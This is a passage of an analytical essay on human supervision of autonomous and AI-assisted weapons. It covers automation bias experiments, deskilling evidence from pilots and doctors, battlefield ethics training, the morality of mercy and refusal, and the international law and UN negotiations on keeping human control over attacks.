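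U.S. Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, it said the crew had fired in what they believed was self-defence, "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". On this account, the crew did what the Army expected of them, and the procedures allowed them to kill two allies without breaking any rule.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed more than the transponder. According to SpaceNews, a public summary of its 2005 report concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The systems for telling friend from enemy had performed poorly, and the Patriots could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the underlying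 problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

Central Command's statement that the crew fired is compatible with the board's complaint about autonomy, because a crew can give the order to fire while leaving the choice of target almost entirely to the machine. Here automation and procedure together kept the crew from doubting, since the screen showed a threat and the procedures specified how to respond to one.

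The two cases need different remedies. The *Vincennes* crew had the correct altitude on their consoles but didn't look at it, so a better display or a habit of checking might have helped. The Patriot crew had little to check the icon against. Even with five minutes instead of one, they might have learned nothing new without a link to another radar or to the people who knew where friendly aircraft were flying.

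The board still called the Patriot a "substantial success" because the batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A rule that made crews wait for certainty might have saved the three airmen but let some of those missiles through.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot cases suggest that crews trust machines too readily, but two accidents can't show how common the problem is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

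Participants changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. The bias also depended on how much participants knew about AI. Those with a little knowledge seemed overconfident, while those with more were better judges of when to accept the advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft under a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five easier cases, the picture always contained enough information to work out the right answer.

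The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages seem low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the bad advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

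It is encouraging that officer cadets rejected most of the bad advice even under time pressure. Their training may be the reason, but the study can't show that, because the cadets took part three years after the public, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the cadets were already better at the task during practice (77 per cent correct, against 52 for the public).

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6), although in the experiment these advisers were no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting tested systems more would be sensible outside the laboratory, where they should be more reliable, but the result also shows how easily a reassuring label can influence people.

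The cadets switched almost as often when the adviser was a human analyst (6.1 per cent of the time) as when it was an AI (6.5 per cent). Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague, which was also the problem on the *Vincennes*.

People can also trust a machine too little. Both groups left their answer unchanged after correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of the easier trials, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer. Too little trust is still dangerous in a supervisor, since someone who wrongly stops a Phalanx gun may lose the ship.

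A real supervisor's job differs from the experiment in ways that probably make it harder:

- **Order.** Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An operator whose screen already labels a building as a target has no independent first impression to defend.
- **Reliability.** The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A weapon in service should be right far more often, and a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems.
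- **Silence.** The experiment measured whether people follow bad advice, but a supervisor on the loop more often fails by doing nothing, because no alarm has told her that anything is wrong. The experiment could not test this kind of error.

Making a weapon more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch its mistakes. Suppose a weapon chooses wrongly in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and its supervisor catches half of those mistakes, so five get through. If engineers halve the number of wrong choices but the supervisor becomes so trusting that she catches none, five still get through. She no longer makes the system safer, although it is no more dangerous overall than before.

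### Reviewing targets that software has chosen

An officer approving targets from a list may have hours rather than seconds, if the army allows it. Yuval Abraham's source reported 20 seconds per person for Lavender, the best-known figure for such reviews. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say the real issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

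They make this point in a footnote and don't examine the evidence, so it doesn't refute Abraham's source. Both explanations could also be true, since officers may hurry through a list because their commanders have already accepted a high rate of error. A lower standard can cancel out the benefit of careful review. If 100 of 1,000 names on a list are wrong and nobody checks them, 100 mistakes remain. The same number remain if commanders accept a list with 200 wrong names and reviewers catch half.

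American forces have used similar software on a larger scale. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

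None of this shows how long anyone looked at a particular target. Software may speed up data collection, and commanders may use the time saved to allow more judgement on each target or to attack more targets. If twenty people each worked eight hours and covered 1,000 targets between them, they would average under ten minutes of staff time per target, for the decision whether to strike and all their other work on it.

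The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions doesn't establish that a supervisor can stop a weapon in time, because that human might spend an hour on a target or five seconds. Outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spend on each target, what they can see besides the software's recommendation, and how often they reject it. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking, so the army would also have to test reviewers with targets it knows are wrong.

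### Drones that finish the attack by themselves

Jamming is a constant problem for drone pilots in Ukraine. One response is terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last part of its flight. The pilot may be able to call off the attack if the link still works and the designers included an abort command. But armies most want this software for situations where jamming has cut the link, and then the pilot can't call off the attack.

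Designers could make the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact. That would preserve some human control, but an enemy could then protect every target by jamming the link. An army that has bought terminal guidance to get through jamming is unlikely to choose this setting, except perhaps near civilians.

Terminal guidance removes less human judgement than a weapon that searches for its own targets, because the pilot has seen the particular tank or soldier under attack. It is more like a bullet with a long flight time. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to arrive. In that time a soldier could raise his hands, as Ruslan Anitin did, but a pilot without a working link to the drone could not call off the attack.

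### When supervisors do catch errors

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found that people resist automation bias best when a system encourages them to question its output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. An operator can check the software's recommendation independently by marking what she sees before learning what it recommends, then comparing the two. This takes longer, so it suits a planned strike better than a ten-second dive.

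The *Vincennes* inquiry recommended similar changes. It asked the Navy to consider showing altitude directly on the large screens, and to find a way to keep the identification equipment pointed at the aircraft the operator had selected. These changes would shorten the time needed to notice and understand a problem, the steps where the busy supervisor loses the most time in the table above.

The inquiry also proposed that some drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. An army could test its supervisors similarly by mixing attacks they should stop into routine exercises. If only one real attack in a thousand is wrong, a supervisor may go months without seeing a mistake. Adding twenty false targets to every thousand would give her regular practice and show how many she misses. It might also partly answer Vallor's doubt that supervisors can overrule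 decisions they have never had to make.

Exercises can't help a supervisor who has no time to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare her to a driver whose self-driving car suddenly hands back control in a difficult situation on the motorway. If the driver crashes, she becomes a scapegoat for the designers, who never gave her the time or information to take over. An army that puts one person in charge of twenty simultaneous attacks is arguably doing the same thing, because it has someone to blame but no real safeguard.

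Their solution is to decide as much as possible beforehand and use real-time control for late adjustments. In the ambulance case, planners could keep the munitions away from roads and hospitals, make them wait for approval near buildings, and limit how many may dive at once. The supervisor would then face fewer surprises and have more time for each.

Filler also looks to planning in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, comparing the commander of an autonomous weapon to a ship's captain, who is responsible for a collision even if it happens while the captain is asleep. But the captain has left officers on the bridge who can see the other ship and steer away from it. When a munition's supervisor runs out of time, nobody else is there to intervene.

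## Does moral judgement weaken without use, and can training preserve it?

Planting false targets in exercises might help preserve a supervisor's moral judgement, but nobody has shown that it would weaken without such practice. No published study seems to have measured moral deskilling in soldiers who use autonomous systems. Güneysu infers it from the conduct of two wars, only one of which involved heavy use of such systems. *An Empirical Survey that Reveals Common Ground for the Ethical Debate* (2019) asked Dutch military personnel which moral values they associate with autonomous weapons, but didn't test their judgement.

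There is little evidence even about simpler tools, such as the "vision AI" some armies use to label objects on a screen as "vehicle" or "person". The Australian Army Research Centre notes that people assume these labels will improve ethical decisions, but that no evidence yet shows they do. The evidence on moral deskilling is therefore indirect, and the best of it comes from pilots and doctors.

### Pilots without their computers

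In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different amounts of the automation. In one condition, the pilots steered by hand, following a computer's instructions. In another, they had to work out their directions from the instruments. With all the automation off, they also had to remember where they were and where they should go next. A table published by the Flight Safety Foundation shows how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

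The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of their position without a map display. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. The researchers concluded that how well pilots can do this may depend on how actively they supervise the automation, so a pilot who keeps checking the computer's work may lose less of the skill than one who daydreams.

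This experiment was small, and it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost because nobody had tested them before they came to rely on automation. But if soldiers resemble these pilots, those who spend years beside an autonomous weapon might keep their drilled movements longer than their judgement about when to stop them. They might still handle a rifle smoothly but be slow to work out who is in the building.

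### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

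There are several reasons to doubt that lost skill caused all of this:

- **Workload.** The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study didn't record how long they spent looking.
- **Patients.** Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls possible differences between the earlier and later patients a major concern. The study adjusted for some of them, but probably not all.
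- **Chance.** The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if their first results were unusually good.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI software. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

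| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds that an experienced Norwegian doctor would find a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the software as before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so the Norwegian doctors' odds probably didn't fall that much, though a smaller fall is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes their results less certain.

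Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with the software on. Such doctors would have picked up a bad habit but might still have the skill, so they could recover faster than doctors who had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

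AI may also help people learn. In a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*) found that those who had trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. Sánchez (2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) reviews the wider medical evidence and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

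### How far this resembles moral judgement

Noticing things is part of moral judgement in combat. A supervisor who gets used to looking only where the software draws a box may miss a white shirt at the edge of the screen, much as a doctor may miss an adenoma. The supervisor's task is even more like the pilots', because she also has to keep track of who is where and what has changed since she last looked.

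A supervisor who has noticed a family downstairs from a sniper must still decide whether killing the sniper justifies the risk to them. A doctor can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, but the supervisor has no test for whether she weighed those lives correctly. People improve at a skill faster when they learn of their mistakes, so practice may improve this kind of judgement less than it improves colonoscopy, and losing the practice may do less harm.

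People also practise moral judgement outside work, whereas doctors perform colonoscopies only at work. Someone who settles quarrels between her children and keeps awkward promises gets some practice every week. This fits Hovd's view that soldiers bring much of their character with them to war. The medical evidence therefore gives more reason to worry that supervisors will fail to notice things than that their values will decay.

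### Ninety minutes of ethics in Iraq

If moral judgement does fade, training might preserve it. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers halfway through a 15-month tour in Iraq. Army surveys had found that fewer than half of soldiers would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, so the commanding general ordered ethics training for everyone. Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what they would do.

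The researchers compared an anonymous survey of 397 soldiers from before the training with one of 421 soldiers about three months after it.

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed a non-combatant | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
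| Would report a unit member for mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could easily be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that to be likely. The last two rows record attitudes, and a soldier who says he would report a friend may not do so. The first four record conduct, but only what soldiers remembered and chose to report. A soldier who has just learned that his general cares about property has a reason not to admit damaging it. Compensation claims or video from patrols would have been better evidence of what the soldiers did.

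The study also had no comparison group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers couldn't track how any individual changed. But the soldiers in the second survey had seen more combat, which should have made their conduct worse. Across the wider force, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer also reported more misconduct. The training probably did some good, though its effect may be smaller than the survey results suggest.

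It is less clear what the soldiers learned. An hour and a half is too short to build the kind of virtue Vallor describes. Warner and colleagues think the leaders' discussions mattered more than the films, because the discussions changed what the unit expected of its members. The share of soldiers who had met ethical situations they didn't know how to respond to fell from 30.0 to 11.2 per cent. If the soldiers had mainly learned what their officers would tolerate, this supports Hovd's claim that good conduct depends heavily on institutions, and the benefit could disappear under a commander who cared less.

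### Whether simulation carries enough moral weight

A supervisor can rehearse much of her job in a simulator, including spotting an ambulance, rejecting the software's advice and defending her decision to an impatient superior. In one morning, instructors can show her ten cases of a kind she might meet once in a career. But she knows that nobody will die, which is why Vallor doubts that simulators can replace real decisions.

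The Iraq programme counts partly against this doubt, because the soldiers reported better conduct after watching film clips, which put nobody in danger. However, they watched the clips between patrols, and their leaders linked the clips to situations the unit was facing at the time. Much of the moral weight came from the war they were fighting. The result may therefore not carry over to a peacetime supervisor who has only ever worked with simulations.

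*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article published by the Australian Army Research Centre, warns that simulations designed only around victory can desensitise leaders to moral consequences. If a supervisor loses points for every radar that escapes but none for hitting an ambulance, she practises ignoring ambulances. Instructors could at least penalise both, then have her explain her choices to other officers.

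### What armies could do with AI in training

The same article makes several proposals for military education in the Australian Army, which are not Army policy. Leaders would work out their own plans, compare them with the software's, and run "AI-off" drills in which they have to manage without the software. Some exercises would include plausible but wrong recommendations. The aim is to make questioning and overriding the software "trained behaviour—not an act of courage".

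This drill would train officers to interrupt a routine and question the machine. It could help a junior officer who has doubts but doesn't want to hold everyone up, because raising them would be part of her job. But people can also perform a drilled check without thinking. An officer who asks the same three questions before every strike may stop listening to the answers, so the exercises would need to include enough real errors to make the questions worth asking.

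The Polish study gives a reason not to rely too much on drills with the AI switched off. In the months after the software arrived, about 47 per cent of examinations took place without it, far more unaided practice than an occasional drill would provide. If the fall in detection was real and the software caused it, even that much practice didn't prevent it. Casner's conclusion about active supervision suggests also building independent checks into ordinary work. Gunners already use one such check, according to the Australian article. Computers calculate their firing data, but someone must verify it independently against maps and safety limits before they fire. This takes some time, but it keeps the human skill in daily use.

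### A study that could settle the question

An army could test for moral deskilling while it introduces autonomous weapons. It would match companies by role, experience and previous combat, then draw lots to decide which get the weapons first. Some of the companies that get them first would also have regular simulations and practice with the AI switched off, and the rest only the standard training. The companies still waiting for the weapons would be the comparison group. Everyone would take a moral judgement test at the start and then every year for perhaps four years.

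The tests could use virtual attacks like the one on the farmhouse, where armed men turn out to be carrying wounded villagers. Researchers would score separately whether soldiers noticed the reason to stop, how they weighed it and what they did. Judges would rate each soldier's reasoning without knowing which company the soldier came from, and would accept more than one good answer. Some soldiers should take only the final test, because repeated testing is a form of practice.

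The study would have to be large. Suppose that after four years 67 per cent of soldiers in ordinary companies notice the reason to stop, against 60 per cent in companies with the weapons. If each soldier judged one case and the results were independent, researchers would need about 740 soldiers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But soldiers in the same company share officers and habits. With 100 soldiers in a company and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six, to roughly 4,400 in each group. Using several cases per soldier and adjusting for scores on the first test would reduce the number needed.

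Researchers would also have to record how much fighting each company saw. In Warner and colleagues' survey, each point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of unnecessarily damaging property or hitting a non-combatant, so the odds roughly double over ten points. Autonomous weapons may keep soldiers away from combat, so companies that have them could behave better even while their judgement gets worse.

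Finally, the army should take autonomous weapons away from some companies for several months and then test the soldiers again. If their judgement recovered within weeks, as the Norwegian results suggest it might, they had probably become complacent, and regular breaks could help. If it stayed poor, they would need retraining. Researchers should also compare veterans with recruits who have never chosen targets without the software. If Vallor is right, the recruits will do worse because they never had the chance to learn. In that case, the army would have to act while it still had veterans to teach them.

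## Must the decision be open until the moment of force?

Experiments can measure how often soldiers or supervisors stop an attack, but not how much it matters that somebody could have stopped it. Some people would object to a weapon that nobody can recall, even if it killed fewer people by mistake than soldiers do, because nobody could have held back at the moment it struck. Others would answer that the ability to hold back does nothing for the people killed when an attacker doesn't use it.

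### When the facts change

The simplest reason to keep a decision open is that circumstances may change and make it wrong. A soldier who was a lawful target at noon may surrender a minute later, or a child may walk up to a tank that had nobody near it.

On this argument, the chance to stop is useful only for preventing wrongful deaths, so other means may do better. Suppose changed circumstances make 10 of every 1,000 attacks wrongful, and a supervisor with a working link would stop 6 of those. The army should buy better sensors instead if they cost the same and would prevent 8 wrongful attacks, but not if they would prevent only 4.

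### Soldiers who would not shoot

Soldiers sometimes hold back even when they have correctly identified a lawful target. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to kill him. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but this man struck him as a fellow creature, and he didn't fire.

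In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had a similar chance to kill an Austrian who was lighting a cigarette. He too turned to the corporal beside him, but the corporal also refused to shoot.

None of these enemies was wounded or surrendering, so the laws of war allowed the soldiers to kill them, but Orwell and Lussu chose not to shoot. Planners would struggle to turn this kind of mercy into a rule for a weapon. They could program it to ignore men in baths, but they probably wouldn't think of a man holding up his trousers. Mercy also seems to require someone who could have fired, so a machine that ignores bathers because they don't match its list of targets isn't showing mercy.

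That distinction made no difference to the German in the bath. The sergeant beside Graves was willing to shoot him, whereas the corporal beside Lussu refused to shoot the Austrian. Such mercy depends a great deal on who is holding the rifle and what he happens to see. A supervisor who sees only a blurred vehicle on her screen has little to prompt it. Mercy can also endanger others, since the man Orwell spared may have been shooting at Orwell's comrades the next day.

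### Refusing an order

The power to hold back can also protect people from unlawful orders. When Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between American soldiers and fleeing villagers at My Lai, he told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to fly some of them to safety, and his reports helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

Thompson interrupted the killing of the villagers, but nobody had ordered him to take part in it. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, is a clearer case of refusal. He later testified that Lieutenant William Calley had told him to fire on villagers in a ditch and that he had refused. Other soldiers shot them anyway.

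A single refusal will rarely stop a massacre, but the more people an officer needs to carry one out, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or report him. He might need thirty riflemen to kill everyone in a village, but only one willing operator if he has a set of machines. So human soldiers can provide some protection even if most of them would obey.

An operator can still refuse to launch a weapon that she won't be able to recall, but she may not yet know what carrying out the order would do. Maples could see the people in the ditch, whereas an operator ordered to destroy the vehicles in a grid square may discover only after launch that they are full of refugees.

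### Wolfendale on responsible soldiers

An army may also need people who can hold back if it is to be more than an efficient way to kill. In *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, Wolfendale (2008) asks whether armies should give soldiers drugs and implants that improve their performance. One example is propranolol, which might prevent traumatic memories. In one experiment, people who took it before hearing an upsetting story later remembered the details but had little emotional response. Wolfendale argues that emotions help people notice what matters morally, so a drug that dulls emotions may make a soldier less able to see a reason to stop.

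She argues that armies should not use any enhancement that undermines moral responsibility. An army claims to be a justified profession committed to the laws of war, and she thinks this claim requires members who can understand moral reasons and act on them. Soldiers also need to recognise their actions as their own to feel remorse, learn from what they did and return to civilian life.

Wolfendale's argument applies less directly to autonomous weapons. Propranolol affects the soldier's own mind, whereas an autonomous weapon does not reduce the commander's ability to reflect. The commander can still think carefully before the launch and feel remorse afterwards. Wolfendale also notes, citing Frankfurt, that people may be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. Members of an army could therefore be morally responsible even if they could not call off every attack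 right up to impact.

Wolfendale's reasoning may count more heavily against some kinds of drill. If training left soldiers unable to respond to reasons in combat, it would do the same damage as the drugs she worries about. She accepts that extreme stress can temporarily exempt people from responsibility. Whatever the army decided about autonomous weapons, its standing would then depend on drill that left soldiers able to respond to the difference between a telephone and a gun.

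### The claim to fewer wrongful deaths

Imagine a villager who knows that fighting will reach her street tomorrow. If soldiers do the fighting, she has a 3 in 1,000 chance of being killed by mistake. If the army sends machines that nobody can recall, her chance is 2 in 1,000. It would be odd for her to prefer the soldiers because one of them might relent. An army that sent soldiers for that reason would raise her risk by half.

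This is a strong argument if she knows the risks and has no special reason to fear a rare disaster. An enemy soldier might choose differently because he expects lawful attacks, so a lower rate of mistakes protects him less than it protects her. He might prefer an opponent who could spare him while he was washing, but he would also have to consider how many opponents would shoot him after he surrendered.

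A person who is free to show mercy is also free to be cruel. Mercy can also be unfair, as when a soldier spares the men who remind him of his brother and shoots the rest. The frightened and biased soldiers Heller describes would misuse this freedom fairly often.

However, designers of a supervised weapon can separate the power to stop an attack from the power to start one. A supervisor whose only control is an abort button can spare someone but cannot add a victim, whereas a rifleman with the same merciful impulses can also fire at whomever he likes. This favours supervised weapons over soldiers and over weapons that nobody can recall, provided the supervisor has enough time and information. She could still unfairly abort attacks on some groups and not others, and stopping a lawful attack may put her own side at risk.

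### Whether the same objections apply to artillery

Many objections to autonomous weapons also apply to artillery, including the objection that the user may not know exactly whom they will kill. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for an objection that applies only to autonomous weapons and would still hold if those weapons made fewer mistakes.

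They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. In their version, someone who joins an army gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return. He does not give it up to everyone, so a civilian who shoots him may still wrong him. They argue that he can give it up only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding the value of a human life. They think a machine cannot understand this because it has no life of its own to value and cannot fear death.

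They conclude that an officer who sends such a machine wrongs even a lawful target, because she had no right to pass on her permission. They compare her to an accountant who may look at a client's private papers but may not send them to another firm.

A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people he kills, but he makes the targeting decision himself and, unlike a soldier who fires from drill, has the chance to think about what it means. Skerker and colleagues hold that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a combatant uses it. By this standard, a drilled soldier who fires without thinking is also a proper opponent as long as he keeps that capacity. If they are right, how often drilled soldiers deliberate matters much less.

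Their objection also depends on who chooses the target, not on whether the decision stays open until the moment of force, so it doesn't apply to the missile officer even if he cannot call back the missile. Mercy still has a place in their account, because they think a morally mature person can choose not to exercise a right. Their example is a landlord who delays evicting a tenant whose serious illness left them behind on the rent. Orwell did something similar when he held fire.

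The objection may not apply to any weapon that exists today. Skerker and colleagues accept that an unsophisticated weapon is just a means by which a person kills. That would exempt the original Harpy, and if Wood is right that present and near-future systems are not agents, it might exempt those too. The objection applies only to a machine that is sophisticated enough to do its own targeting but cannot understand what it is doing. Skerker and colleagues argue that such a machine is possible, because it could follow the laws of war well just by getting the facts right and reacting quickly.

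Even then, soldiers might agree to face such machines. In Skerker and colleagues' account, soldiers give up their rights partly because everyone benefits from the arrangement. If machines made fewer mistakes and accepted surrender more reliably, soldiers on both sides might benefit from a rule allowing such machines. Skerker and colleagues would say that a soldier can't make this agreement with a machine. He could perhaps make it with the officer who sends the machine, but they deny this too, because they think the machine's own targeting comes between the officer and the victim. That reply is persuasive only if the machine is more than a tool.

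### What the law requires during an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule covers the people carrying out an attack as well as those who planned it.

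Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight, meaning those who are in the enemy's power, who clearly show that they want to surrender, or who are too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. An attacker must not target anyone whom he recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight.

The duty to cancel an attack probably does not require a weapon that someone can recall. It governs what people do when new facts become apparent, and they can't breach it by failing to stop a weapon they can't stop. Otherwise ordinary artillery shells would be unlawful, and states don't treat them that way. The ICRC took a similar view in September 2026, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. The ICRC said that humanitarian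 law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

But an army can't avoid the duty just by buying weapons it can't stop. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. Suppose a commander has one munition she can recall and one she can't, and expects civilians to move through the area during a forty-minute search. If she picks the one she can't recall without a good reason, she may break the law before she launches it. She must also cancel any part of the attack she still can, such as a second wave that hasn't taken off.

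How early a commander can make the decision depends largely on what counts as one attack. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) argues that the law requires human judgement and control over individual attacks, and warns that states could weaken this requirement by broadening the meaning of "an attack". If a week-long search of a province counts as a single attack, a commander could make one legal judgement on Monday to cover everything the weapon hits until Sunday.

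Article 41 raises a similar problem for a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. The duty falls on people rather than the weapon, so the question is whether the user should have expected somebody to surrender. She might reasonably not expect it when attacking an unmanned radar, but she should expect it from infantry who have run out of ammunition.

The limits on the defence of superior orders assume that a person who can refuse stands between the order and the killing. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders is excused only if he had a legal duty to obey, he didn't know that the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The principle is older than the treaty. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley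 of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai, although he said that he had followed his captain's orders.

An operator who launches an autonomous weapon has the same duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. But an order to attack a radar on an empty hillside is not manifestly unlawful, and an ambulance arriving later does not make it so. By then it may be too late for anyone to refuse, and the rule on superior orders doesn't require that anyone still be able to.

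### What the UN text says about stopping a weapon

States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. It then lists measures states should take. The table compares these measures with a munition that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after forty minutes.

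| Measure in the December 2025 text | Could the munition comply? |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Yes, before launch |
| Users limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Yes |
| The system cannot significantly change its mission without a human | Yes |
| Users can deactivate it in time "and/or" it has a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Yes, because it has a timer |
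| Users keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Yes if it hunts radars, but apparently not if it hunts soldiers |

The words "and/or" allow a timer to replace a person who can intervene, so the text called for human control but not for a decision that stays open until the moment of force.

The experts argued about this point at their last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, the draft then included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The delegates also discussed wording under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", which would have come much closer to keeping the decision open. Singapore objected that the wording contradicted the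 idea of autonomy and would be impossible to follow in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away.

The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought people were likely to read the older phrase as requiring continuous control. It argued that people could exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Canada thought the necessary actions could come before or during an attack, depending on the context. Bangladesh warned that a reference to "indirect" control should not reduce human involvement to a remote formality. The United States had already said, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, that context-appropriate human judgement and control was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law.

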